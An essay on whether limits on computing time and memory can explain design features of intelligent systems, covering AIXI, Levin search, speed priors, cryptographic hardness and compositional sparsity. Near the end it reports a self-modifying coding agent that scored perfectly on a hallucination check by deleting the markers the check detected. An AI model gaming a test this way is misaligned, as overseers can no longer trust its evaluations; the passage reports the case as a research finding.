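# Time and memory limits as a source of design principles for intelligent systems

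## The claim that limits on computation shape intelligence

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Theories of intelligence mostly leave it out. The best-known ideal model, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is little help to anyone building an intelligent system. The hard design choices (how many layers, how much memory, how long to compute before acting) only arise for a machine that can run out of time or memory.

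Some researchers conclude that a theory of intelligence should start from the limits on computation. A resource bound is a limit on running time, memory, program length or circuit size, and a design feature is any property that an engineer can choose to build in, such as depth or a rule for when to stop thinking. These researchers claim that resource bounds explain design features because only certain structures work well within the bounds, and that those structures can be identified mathematically.

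### Three versions

In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) hold that all intelligence, natural or artificial, rests on a few fundamental principles, one of which follows from efficient computability. Any function that a computer can quickly evaluate can be broken into small parts with few inputs each. They think this explains why deep networks need depth.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed that AI researchers give up the goal of perfect rationality, which no machine can achieve, and look for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Kosoy's *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* puts computational resource constraints first on its list of problems for a mathematical theory of agents.

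Each version of the claim applies the limit to something different. Poggio and Gabrieli apply it to the functions that are worth learning. Kosoy applies it to the agent, which has to learn and plan in reasonable time. Russell and Subramanian hold the machine fixed and let the program vary. One version could therefore be right and another wrong.

In their blog post, Poggio and Gabrieli call their second principle, genericity, "more conjectural". It is roughly the idea that the functions worth learning provide simple signals that a training algorithm can follow. In a draft book, *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) calls both principles "logical inevitabilities". But he derives genericity there from an assumption that the choice of coordinates makes no difference, which is not a limit on time or memory, so the blog post's wording seems safer.

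### Experiment first, theory afterwards

Many people who build AI systems would object that useful designs come from experiment first, and that theory explains them later, if at all.

The day after Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a December 2017 prize lecture, Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied with examples of inventions that preceded the theory behind them (Synced, 2017). *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* says that the telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. LeCun's explanation is that theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. At least one of his examples, the computer coming before computer science, is doubtful, since Alan Turing described a universal machine in 1936, more than a decade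 before anyone had a working stored-program computer. LeCun's more damaging claim is that researchers dropped neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, although the networks worked in practice. If he is right, insisting on theory first set the field back.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a related conclusion from seventy years of AI research, that general methods that can use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge of the domain. Massive search beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to exploit human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning by self-play succeeded at Go. Sutton thinks researchers work as if the computation available to an agent were constant, although it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a research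 project. A design that suits today's limit may therefore be a bad one once more computation is available.

Sutton, though, objects to building in knowledge about chess, speech or vision, and a theorem about memory is not knowledge of that kind. He wants engineers to build in general "meta-methods", and the modern vision systems he contrasts with the failed ones still use convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Convolution is one of the features that Poggio and Gabrieli say their first principle explains. The two sides can therefore agree about what works while disagreeing about whether anyone could have discovered it by reasoning from limits. In this case, the explanation came decades after convolution, which nobody had discovered that way.

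Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, challenges Sutton's lesson in a different way, by asking whether large language models are an example of it. A program can generate as many games of chess or Go as needed by playing against itself. Rogers argues that text is different because people had to write it, so scaling up a language model means relying more on human knowledge. She may well be right (Sutton himself has called it an open question). Her argument gives the theorists little support, however, because she calls for more good human data and better incentives for the people who supply it.

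Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory, acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that engineers still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. The exceptions they give include scaling laws that help allocate computing power, recipes for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, and a few optimisers. None of these comes from a proof that a machine with limited time or memory needs a particular feature. They expect a theory that resembles physics. It would use measurements and approximations to predict how training goes, and would have less to do with what is possible in principle.

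In an interview with Petillo, Kosoy replies to the experimenters that nobody can extrapolate reliably from measurements without an underlying theory. A trend may hold only until the system enters a different regime or people switch to other algorithms, and neither change can be predicted from the trend line. She adds that algorithms are mathematical objects, so one can study them without waiting for data. These are good reasons to want a theory, but only particular cases can show whether one that starts from resource bounds can produce designs.

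### Time, memory and circuits

The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the size n of its input. Finding the largest of n numbers takes n − 1 comparisons, and comparing every number with every other takes about n²/2. Memory use is the number of storage cells the algorithm needs, also as a function of n. A program that reads a list once has to store only the largest number so far if it is finding the maximum, but it has to store the whole list if it will then print it backwards.

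What matters most is whether the growth is polynomial (n, n², n³ and so on) or exponential (2ⁿ). On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Input size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

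The difference between polynomial and exponential running time bears on Sutton's point about growing computing power. A machine that is a thousand times faster lets an n³ algorithm handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but lets a 2ⁿ algorithm handle only about ten more items. Arguments based on this difference therefore still hold after hardware improves a great deal, unlike arguments based on the memory of a particular chip.

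Perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time if the rules set no limit on the length of a game. Machines still beat the world champion, because the real board is only eight by eight and winning does not require perfect play.

A complexity class is the set of problems that some algorithm can solve within a stated resource bound. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a rail network connects two given stations. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some of a hundred large numbers add up to exactly a given total. Simple addition can confirm a correct selection, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections to search. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but every known method still takes exponential time on the hardest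 inputs.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A program can go through the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, so it needs little space even when the number of lines is exponential. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

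A circuit is a fixed network of simple gates that computes a function. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long the computation takes when gates work in parallel wherever possible. For example, a circuit can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among its input bits is odd, using gates that each combine two bits. With 1,024 input bits, updating a running answer one bit at a time takes 1,023 gates and a depth of 1,023. Combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of gates but reduces the depth to 10.

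Neural networks resemble circuits, with layers in place of levels of gates, so arguments about architecture often draw on results about circuit depth. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is one of the few problems for which limits have been proved. In the 1980s complexity theorists showed that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity as the input grows, even when each gate can take any number of inputs.

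### Worst cases, typical cases and unproven conjectures

Inputs of the same size can differ a lot in difficulty. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, makes about 25 million comparisons on a million numbers in random order. In its simplest form, it makes about 500 billion if the numbers are already in order, which is its worst case. The 25 million figure is its average case, and any average assumes some distribution over inputs.

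In learning, the gap between worst-case theory and practice is enormous. Kosoy told Petillo that some theorems show no efficient algorithm can learn arbitrary data, even when a neural network could express exactly the right model. Yet training often succeeds on real problems, so those problems must have some helpful property. She says nobody has described this property mathematically, but she suspects it has to do with how things divide into parts. Poggio and Gabrieli would offer their two principles as an explanation. An engineer can therefore learn rather little from a worst-case theorem alone about systems that learn from ordinary data. Simon and colleagues observe that the most promising work on deep learning prioritizes accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds.

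A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, so its hardness is average-case. The usual candidate is the multiplication of two primes. It is easy to calculate that 53 × 61 = 3,233, and recovering the primes from 3,233 takes only a little trial division. If the primes have a thousand digits each, a laptop can still multiply them almost instantly, but no known method for ordinary computers could recover them in a reasonable time.

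Modern cryptography, which assumes that one-way functions exist, is probably the best counterexample to LeCun's history. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a Windows on Theory blog post on the same dispute, also compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. Theory ended that period. Diffie and Hellman started from a problem they believed was hard and used it to design a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key.

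Still, nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP. A theorem that depends on an unproven conjecture is conditional, and the conjecture has to be stated as an assumption. The typical proof shows that a fast algorithm for some new problem would yield a fast algorithm for an old one that is widely believed to be hard. This is respectable evidence that the new problem is hard too, and Kosoy hopes for conjectures in AI that are as well supported as those of cryptography.

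Complexity theorists settle for conditional results because it is very hard to prove lower bounds, which state that a problem needs at least a certain amount of time or number of gates. A lower bound has to rule out every faster or smaller method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a single algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy. Intuition is also a poor guide. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires on the order of n² steps, as the school method does. Within about a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a student who had heard the conjecture, found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps.

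There are far more functions on n bits than small circuits, so nearly every function needs a circuit of exponential size. Yet for a specific function in NP, the best lower bound proved for general circuits is a little over 3n gates. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich partly explained this gap in the 1990s by proving that, if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, a broad family of proof methods cannot be used to prove that any problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size. This family includes the methods behind most known circuit lower bounds.

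This matters for intelligence because the claim that intelligent systems need feature X is a lower bound, meaning that every system without X fails within the resource limit. Showing that X is enough is much easier, since one working construction proves it. Poggio and Gabrieli's step from efficient computability to small parts is such a construction and requires no conjecture. It does not show that a network needs depth, which is harder to prove.

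### Four questions for any such argument

Anyone who claims to have got a design feature out of a resource bound should be able to answer these:

1. Which resource is scarce? A system that is short of memory may have plenty of time, and the remedy for one shortage can make the other worse.
2. What has someone proved, and on what assumption? The answer may be an unconditional theorem, a result that needs P ≠ NP or one-way functions, or only an analogy. A worst-case theorem may also have no bearing on typical data.
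3. Which design feature follows? Some theorems rule out one architecture and leave open what should replace it.
4. Which came first, the theory or the feature? Diffie and Hellman had the hardness assumption before they had the design. With convolution it was the other way round, and an explanation of something that engineers already had is weaker evidence than a prediction, since the theorist knew which answer to aim for.

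## Universal programs with a time limit

The most direct way to bring a resource bound into a theory of intelligence is to take an ideal that ignores such bounds and give it a time limit. Hutter did this with AIXI, and Leonid Levin and Jürgen Schmidhuber did it with search and prediction methods from the same theory.

### Prediction and action without limits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

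No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. That program would itself be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string would not be complex after all. (If the program for K were enormous, a larger number than a billion would do.)

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on the same idea. Suppose that a universal computer takes coin flips as its program. A particular program p, with length |p| in bits, comes up with probability 2^−|p|, so the probability that the output begins with x is

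M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

M, the universal prior, gives a 10-bit program 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. To predict the next bit, one discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and takes the weighted average of the rest. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable. Hutter (2003) shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the expected squared errors, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the true source, plus a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is at most about 350, plus the constant.

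AIXI's hypotheses about its surroundings are also programs, weighted in the same way, and it drops those that contradict its history. To find a plan's expected reward, it multiplies the reward the plan would get under each remaining program by that program's weight and adds the results. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, observes what happens, and repeats the calculation.

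AIXI ignores running time when it weights programs. Hutter gives the example of RSA, a cipher that anyone could break by finding the two prime factors of a large public number. AIXI would learn to decrypt RSA messages from very little data, because a short program can find the factors by trying every possibility. The program would take longer than the age of the universe to run, but this does not affect its weight. Hutter regards separating learning from computing time as one of the insights that made an elegant theory possible.

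AIXI is even harder to compute than the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that in general no program can even approximate its actions by producing a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one. Hutter had written in 2003 that a program could do this. One obstacle is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but a program that calculates both values ever more precisely can never establish that they are equal. Another obstacle, for an agent with an infinite future, is that the standard definition of value assumes that the agent survives forever. To avoid both problems, Leike and Hutter accepted any action within a small margin of the best and changed the definition of value, which gives an agent that a program can approximate.

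They also held that an ideal agent that no program can approximate would be "useless to guide practical research". The repaired AIXI meets this lenient standard, but nobody can tell how long the approximating program must run before its answer is any good.

### Levin search and its price

Levin described his universal search in 1973. It applies to problems where a solution is easy to check: given x and a function g that is quick to compute, find some y with g(y) = x. Factoring is an example, with multiplication as g. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share 2^−|p| of the time. It works in phases:

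1. In phase i, run every program of up to i bits for 2^i × 2^−|p| steps. In phase 10, for example, an 8-bit program gets four steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
2. Whenever a program outputs a candidate y, compute g(y) and stop if the result is x.
3. If no candidate passes, go on to the next phase, in which every program runs for twice as long.

The shares add up to at most the whole, provided that no program is the beginning of another. If p finds the answer in t steps, including the check, the search takes about 2^|p| × t steps. Suppose the best program takes a million steps. On a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second (roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers), the search takes about 19 minutes if that program is 50 bits long, and 40 billion years if it is 100 bits long.

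Complexity theory treats the factor 2^|p| as a constant because it does not grow with the input. So if P = NP, Levin search already finds solutions to every solvable problem in NP in polynomial time, and no one has to discover a new algorithm. However, the factor is so large that the search would still be too slow to be useful.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid multiplying by 2^|p|. His algorithm starts from a slow program that defines the problem and divides its time between three activities. It spends 10% going through all possible proofs in some formal system, looking for a proof that another program p computes the same function within a time bound t_p. Another 10% goes to calculating these bounds for the input at hand. With the remaining 80% it runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then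 2, then 4 and so on, until one finishes. Hutter proved that the total time on input x is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c,

where p is any program that has such a proof, and c and d depend on p but not on x. Consider the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps, and faster methods exist. If there is one that takes n² log n steps, together with a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm is already within about a factor of five of it on large enough matrices, though nobody has found it.

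However, this method still requires a search, through proofs instead of programs. The constant c grows like 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, c is more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning to theorists who leave constants out.

### AIXItl

When Hutter came to put limits on AIXI, he first considered the obvious method, which is to include only environments that a short, fast program can simulate. He rejected it because the resulting agent would be sure to beat only those planners that work through every line of play, and a chess program of that sort plays very badly in reasonable time. He put the limits on the agents instead. AIXItl takes a maximum length l and a maximum time t, and finds its action as follows:

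1. Before starting, go through all strings of a certain length l_P and pick out those that prove, for some program, that it never overestimates its own future reward. Keep these programs.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far for at most t steps. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. Take the action that has the highest estimate, observe the result and begin the next cycle.

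The proofs prevent a program from being selected simply because it prints a huge estimate. Hutter proved that, measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that has such a proof and stays within the limits. Each cycle takes time of order t × 2^l, a figure given in his first account of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

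With l = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. If each runs for a single step, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about 40,000 years to choose one action. Any program that does something interesting would need more than 100 bits, which is less than 13 bytes, and far more than one step. The machine must also search for proofs. It does this only once, but Hutter expects the search to take far more computation than the cycles, since a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

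The guarantee also covers only programs that can justify their actions with a provable estimate of reward. A program might act very well without being able to do this. Hutter doubts that good decisions can be made without some kind of justification, but he concedes that it may not be possible to turn that justification into an estimate of reward in a reasonable time.

Limiting program time and length produces an agent that one could in principle run, but it doesn't produce any design feature. AIXItl runs programs regardless of their contents, and the search determines whether the winning program uses depth, memory or planning.

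### Penalising slow hypotheses

Schmidhuber applied the time limit to how hypotheses are weighted. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so a 50-bit program that runs for a trillion years has twice the weight of a 51-bit program that finishes immediately. In *The New AI*, he starts from the postulate that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. His speed prior, published in 2002, meets this condition.

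In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) analyzed how well speed priors predict and how much computation time they need. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program p that prints the data in t steps the weight 2^−2|p| / t. They proposed a variant with the weight 2^−|p| / t, under which doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does making it one bit longer. They proved that the variant predicts almost as well as someone who knows the true source, as long as a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. On a deterministic sequence of n bits that some program computes in polynomial time, the variant makes on the order of log n errors at most. They proved the same bound for Schmidhuber's prior on deterministic sequences but left the case of random sources open.

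So fast sources are learnable from little data. The times needed to compute the predictions are less encouraging:

| Prior | Time on arbitrary sequences | Time on sequences that some program computes in polynomial time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | exponential | polynomial |
| Variant of Filan and colleagues | doubly exponential | exponential |

Filan and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm computes either prior on arbitrary sequences. The one "polynomial" in the table is less useful than it seems. The algorithm behind Schmidhuber's prior goes through programs in the same phases as Levin search, so it completes program p only after about 2^|p| × t steps. For a fixed p, the factor 2^|p| is again a constant, but it grows exponentially with the program's length. Penalizing slow programs reduces their influence on the prediction, but the predictor still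 has to run exponentially many programs to find out which ones are fast.

### Does an exhaustive search explain anything?

*When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (nostalgebraist, 2018) bases an objection on a pattern these constructions share. Let S be the set of strategies that an agent could actually carry out, and let R be the rule "find the best strategy in S and follow it". R does about as well as the best strategy in S, so it seems a good definition of ideal reasoning. But the agent usually can't carry out R, because searching S takes more computation than any strategy in S may use. In AIXItl, for example, S contains the programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, and R takes about 2^l times as long as any of them.

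Anything an engineer builds is a single member of S. Averaging over several models, or distrusting complicated ones, may be wise. But if a real machine can do these things, some member of S already does them, and R adds only the benefit of doing them on an impossible scale. So we can learn nothing from R about how a real reasoner works inside. nostalgebraist also denies that good reasoners are approximations of R. A grandmaster will often play the same move as somebody who polled every chess player alive and gave most weight to the winners, but that does not mean the grandmaster is conducting a rough poll.

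In the discussion under the post, nostalgebraist added that such theories look convincing because they can always explain a method after it has worked. Many machine learning techniques resemble Bayesian averaging over a set of models, but "we didn't get neural networks from Bayesian first principles," and most of the progress has come from better sets of models.

Hutter's partial answer is that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem. AIXI is meant to supply the definition, and it reduces AI to what he calls "(mere) computational questions". Other defenders treat AIXI as the limit that real agents approach as they gain computing power. They doubt that how a very capable agent copes with limited resources will much affect its behaviour. They also think AIXI's failures as a model deserve exact mathematical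 study, because they show what a better model must contain.

This is a reasonable defence of AIXI as a statement of the goal, which may be enough for some questions about very capable agents. But as a reply to nostalgebraist, it concedes the main point. If it hardly matters how an agent copes with limited computation, an engineer won't learn how to cope with it by studying AIXI. Orseau and Ring, who work in Hutter's tradition, also held in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that none of the work from Solomonoff to AIXI amounted to a practical theory, since it ignored real-world constraints.

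nostalgebraist does leave one way out. A theory of this kind can have practical content if the set S is weak enough that something feasible lies outside it.

### What would follow if universal prediction were easy

Exhaustive search is crude, and a cleverer algorithm might make the same predictions quickly. Complexity theorists have established exactly which conditions would make this possible.

Suppose that the data come from a random program, as in Solomonoff's theory, but the program must run in polynomial time. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) showed that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could predict such data about as well as anyone. In outline, a random program's output is easy to compute. If every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert, an efficient algorithm can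 work backwards from the data to a roughly random choice among the programs that would have produced them. Running those programs further gives the next bits with about the right probabilities.

The converse is also true. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. A predictor with unlimited time could find the seed and predict every later bit, but an efficient one can only guess. (Epiplexity, a recent measure of what a limited observer can learn from data, is based on this difference.) Therefore, apart from technicalities about which input lengths count, efficient universal prediction is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

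Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, linked the same question to Kolmogorov complexity. They considered the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a polynomial time limit. Unlike K, this length can be computed, by running every candidate program up to the time limit. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong on at least a fraction of strings that shrinks no faster than polynomially as the strings get longer. Surprisingly little hardness is enough. Most strings are incompressible, so always answering with the string's own length is nearly always off by only a few bits.

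*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) studies Pessiland, Impagliazzo's name for a world in which typical problems in NP are hard but one-way functions do not exist, so people have neither fast algorithms nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that such a world would at least have powerful learning algorithms that need no prior knowledge of the data's distribution. They built these algorithms by combining Solomonoff's theory with the predictor of Impagliazzo and Levin.

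Of the results on universal programs with a time limit, these bear most directly on real machines, because the scarce resource is time, the hardness is average-case, and the assumption is the one behind modern cryptography. If that assumption holds, no efficient learner can handle everything that a fast program might generate, so anyone who builds one has to design it for a narrower kind of data. The theorems don't show which kind to choose, which is the question that matters for design. They average over random programs, and a learner that fails on pseudorandom strings may still do very well on photographs and English prose.

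### Legg's theorem

Program length is also a resource, and Shane Legg (2006) proved an unconditional lower bound on it in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* A predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Legg showed that any computable predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

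Any simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. To prove this, we can use the predictor to build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one it predicts, so that it is wrong at every step. Generating this sequence takes only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

Legg also showed that mathematicians could not fully analyse such predictors. Every consistent system of axioms has a complexity threshold. For any level above that threshold, nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, although predictors that do so exist.

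AIXItl is only an apparent counterexample, because running time can substitute for program length. Its code is short, needing only the three numbers l, t and l_P beyond a fixed core. But a short program that runs every l-bit program for t steps can predict any sequence that one of them generates fast enough. There is still a sequence it fails to predict, but that sequence takes even longer to compute.

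The theorem is therefore less relevant to engineering than it might seem, and it doesn't establish why capable language models need billions of parameters. The proof uses sequences designed to make one particular predictor fail, and each bit takes at least as long to produce as that predictor takes to guess it. Nobody has shown that much real-world data is like this.

### From theory to working systems

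Veness and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an agent based on AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced AIXI's two impossible steps, which are considering all programs and examining every possible future. The agent makes predictions with context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits and use a longer history in some situations than in others. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from Go programs that samples a limited number of futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

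Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, can calculate the exact weighted average over all context trees that look back at most ten bits. There are about 10^181 such trees, but the algorithm updates only eleven nodes for each new bit. This works because the average for a tree splits into the averages for its branches, which the algorithm can compute separately and then combine. This meets nostalgebraist's condition, because the average is not itself one of the trees and a laptop can compute it. In her search for what she calls a frugal prior, Kosoy is trying to find a set of hypotheses that has this kind of advantage and is rich enough for the real world.

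Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a version of Pacman and Kuhn poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. He thought this would end the complaint that AIXI was only a theory. The result does show that AIXI can lead to a computable agent, but the games are tiny (Kuhn poker uses three cards), and context trees can learn only simple patterns in recent bits. Such an agent could not learn to distinguish two faces in photographs in any realistic amount of time. The two methods that made the agent feasible already existed, and AIXI served as a plan for combining them, so the design did not come from a resource bound.

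Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself. One part works on the task, while another searches for a proof that a particular change to the code would bring more reward than continuing the search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. The theory accounts for limited time by requiring the proof to include the time that the search and the rewrite take. Schmidhuber proved that every change the machine makes is the best available one, relative to its axioms. But the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, which probably rules out nearly all improvements to a program of realistic size in a messy environment, and no Gödel machine has ever done useful work.

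*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) keeps the self-rewriting but replaces the proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. An agent edits its own program, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, and any of them may be used to produce later versions, even those with poor scores, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from changes to the program around it, such as better editing tools and generating several solutions to choose from.

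The idea worked because testing is practical where proof is not, but testing does not provide the guarantee that a proof would. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of stopping its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on to detect such claims.

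## Why efficiently computable functions break into small parts

AIXItl and Levin search run programs without regard to their contents. Tomaso Poggio, who studies brains and learning machines at MIT, instead looks for a property that all fast programs share, and he proposes that they break into small parts. The alternative to evaluating a function is to store all its values in a table, so we first explain why that fails.

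### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block replied in 1981 with an imaginary machine that passes without thinking. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of up to an hour in a table, and the machine looks up the conversation so far and types the next line. Block concluded that sensible conversation alone cannot establish intelligence.

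The table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains around 10^80. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a judge who types only a hundred words, or about 600 characters, can choose from about 2^600 messages, or about 4 × 10^180.

Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the lookup table is still finite, so it is mathematically possible for a program to pass the Turing test. A sceptic therefore has to claim that every program that passes is impractically large or slow, which is a claim about complexity. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats the table as an extreme case of using memory to save time, since a machine with enough memory hardly needs to compute.

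Hector Levesque used arithmetic to make a similar point in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). Someone who can't add could give the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers by looking it up in a book, but the book would need 10^200 entries. A book that fits on a shelf and always leads to the right sum has to contain a method of addition, and anyone who has mastered that method can add.

Block argued against the idea that passing the Turing test logically proves intelligence. Shieber (2006) requires only a statistical proof, based on modest assumptions about which machines could physically exist. If a table of stored replies covers at most 10^80 of the 10^180 possible messages, the chance that it covers a message the judge picks at random is at most 10^−100. Shieber models the test on the interactive proofs of complexity theory, in which a questioner keeps asking random questions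 until luck can no longer plausibly explain the right answers.

The arithmetic is correct, but real judges do not pick messages at random, and a large language model has been trained on written replies to most of the things people usually ask. Its compact size is good evidence of computation only for questions that go well beyond what it could have stored.

### Counting small circuits

We can make the same point exactly by counting functions of a few bits. A function that takes ten bits and returns one bit has a table of 1,024 rows. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^1024 such functions.

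To design a circuit of 50 two-input gates with ten inputs, a designer chooses for each gate one of 16 operations (a table of four rows has 2⁴ possible fillings) and two sources, each of which is one of the ten inputs or one of the 50 gates. That makes at most 16 × 60² = 57,600 choices per gate and 57,600^50, or about 2^791, for the whole circuit. The number of functions is lower, because many circuits compute the same function and some choices produce loops. There are 2^1024 functions from ten bits to one bit, so at most about one in 2^233, or about 10^70, has a circuit this small.

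With ten input bits, describing the circuit takes 791 bits, slightly fewer than the 1,024 needed to write out the table. With 100 input bits, the table has about 10^30 rows, while describing a circuit with a million gates takes about 44 million bits. If a system that small gives the right answer on every input, the function must be one of the very rare ones that have a short description. This argument doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't show what the rare functions look like.

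### Compositional sparsity

By Poggio's theorem, every function a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) calls a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each read at most a small, constant number of variables. The number of these simpler functions must also grow at most polynomially with d. One can draw such a function as a network of arrows without loops, running from the inputs through the intermediate results to the output.

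A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and what the next state is. The proof turns a run of this machine into a circuit:

1. Draw the run as a grid with one row for each time step and one column for each tape cell. In T steps the head can travel at most T cells in either direction, so about T rows and 2T columns are enough. Each square records the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state.
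2. The head moves at most one cell per step. The contents of a square therefore depend on only three squares in the row above, the one directly over it and that square's two neighbours.
3. The machine has finitely many symbols and states, so a fixed number of bits describes a square. One small circuit, the same everywhere, computes the new square from the three old ones, and its gates need no more than three inputs each.
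4. Put a copy of this circuit in every square. That takes about 2T² copies, which is polynomial in the input size if T is.

A machine that takes n² steps on an n-bit input runs for T = 10,000 steps on 100 bits, and the grid has about 200 million squares. A more careful construction needs only on the order of T log T gates. Danhofer and colleagues start from that construction and split any gate with many inputs into a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND gate with 12 inputs becomes 11 two-input gates in four levels.

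Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, extends the result to functions of real numbers by rounding each input to n bits and each output to m bits. If the machine runs in time polynomial in n + m, a circuit of polynomial size exists for every choice of n and m. If the function never changes faster than a fixed rate, finer rounding can make the error arbitrarily small.

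This text, from October 2025, lists GPT-5 as its second author. An appendix mistakenly gives the NOT gate a threshold of 1 instead of 0, so the formula outputs 0 for every input. The theorem still holds because the correct gate is just as small.

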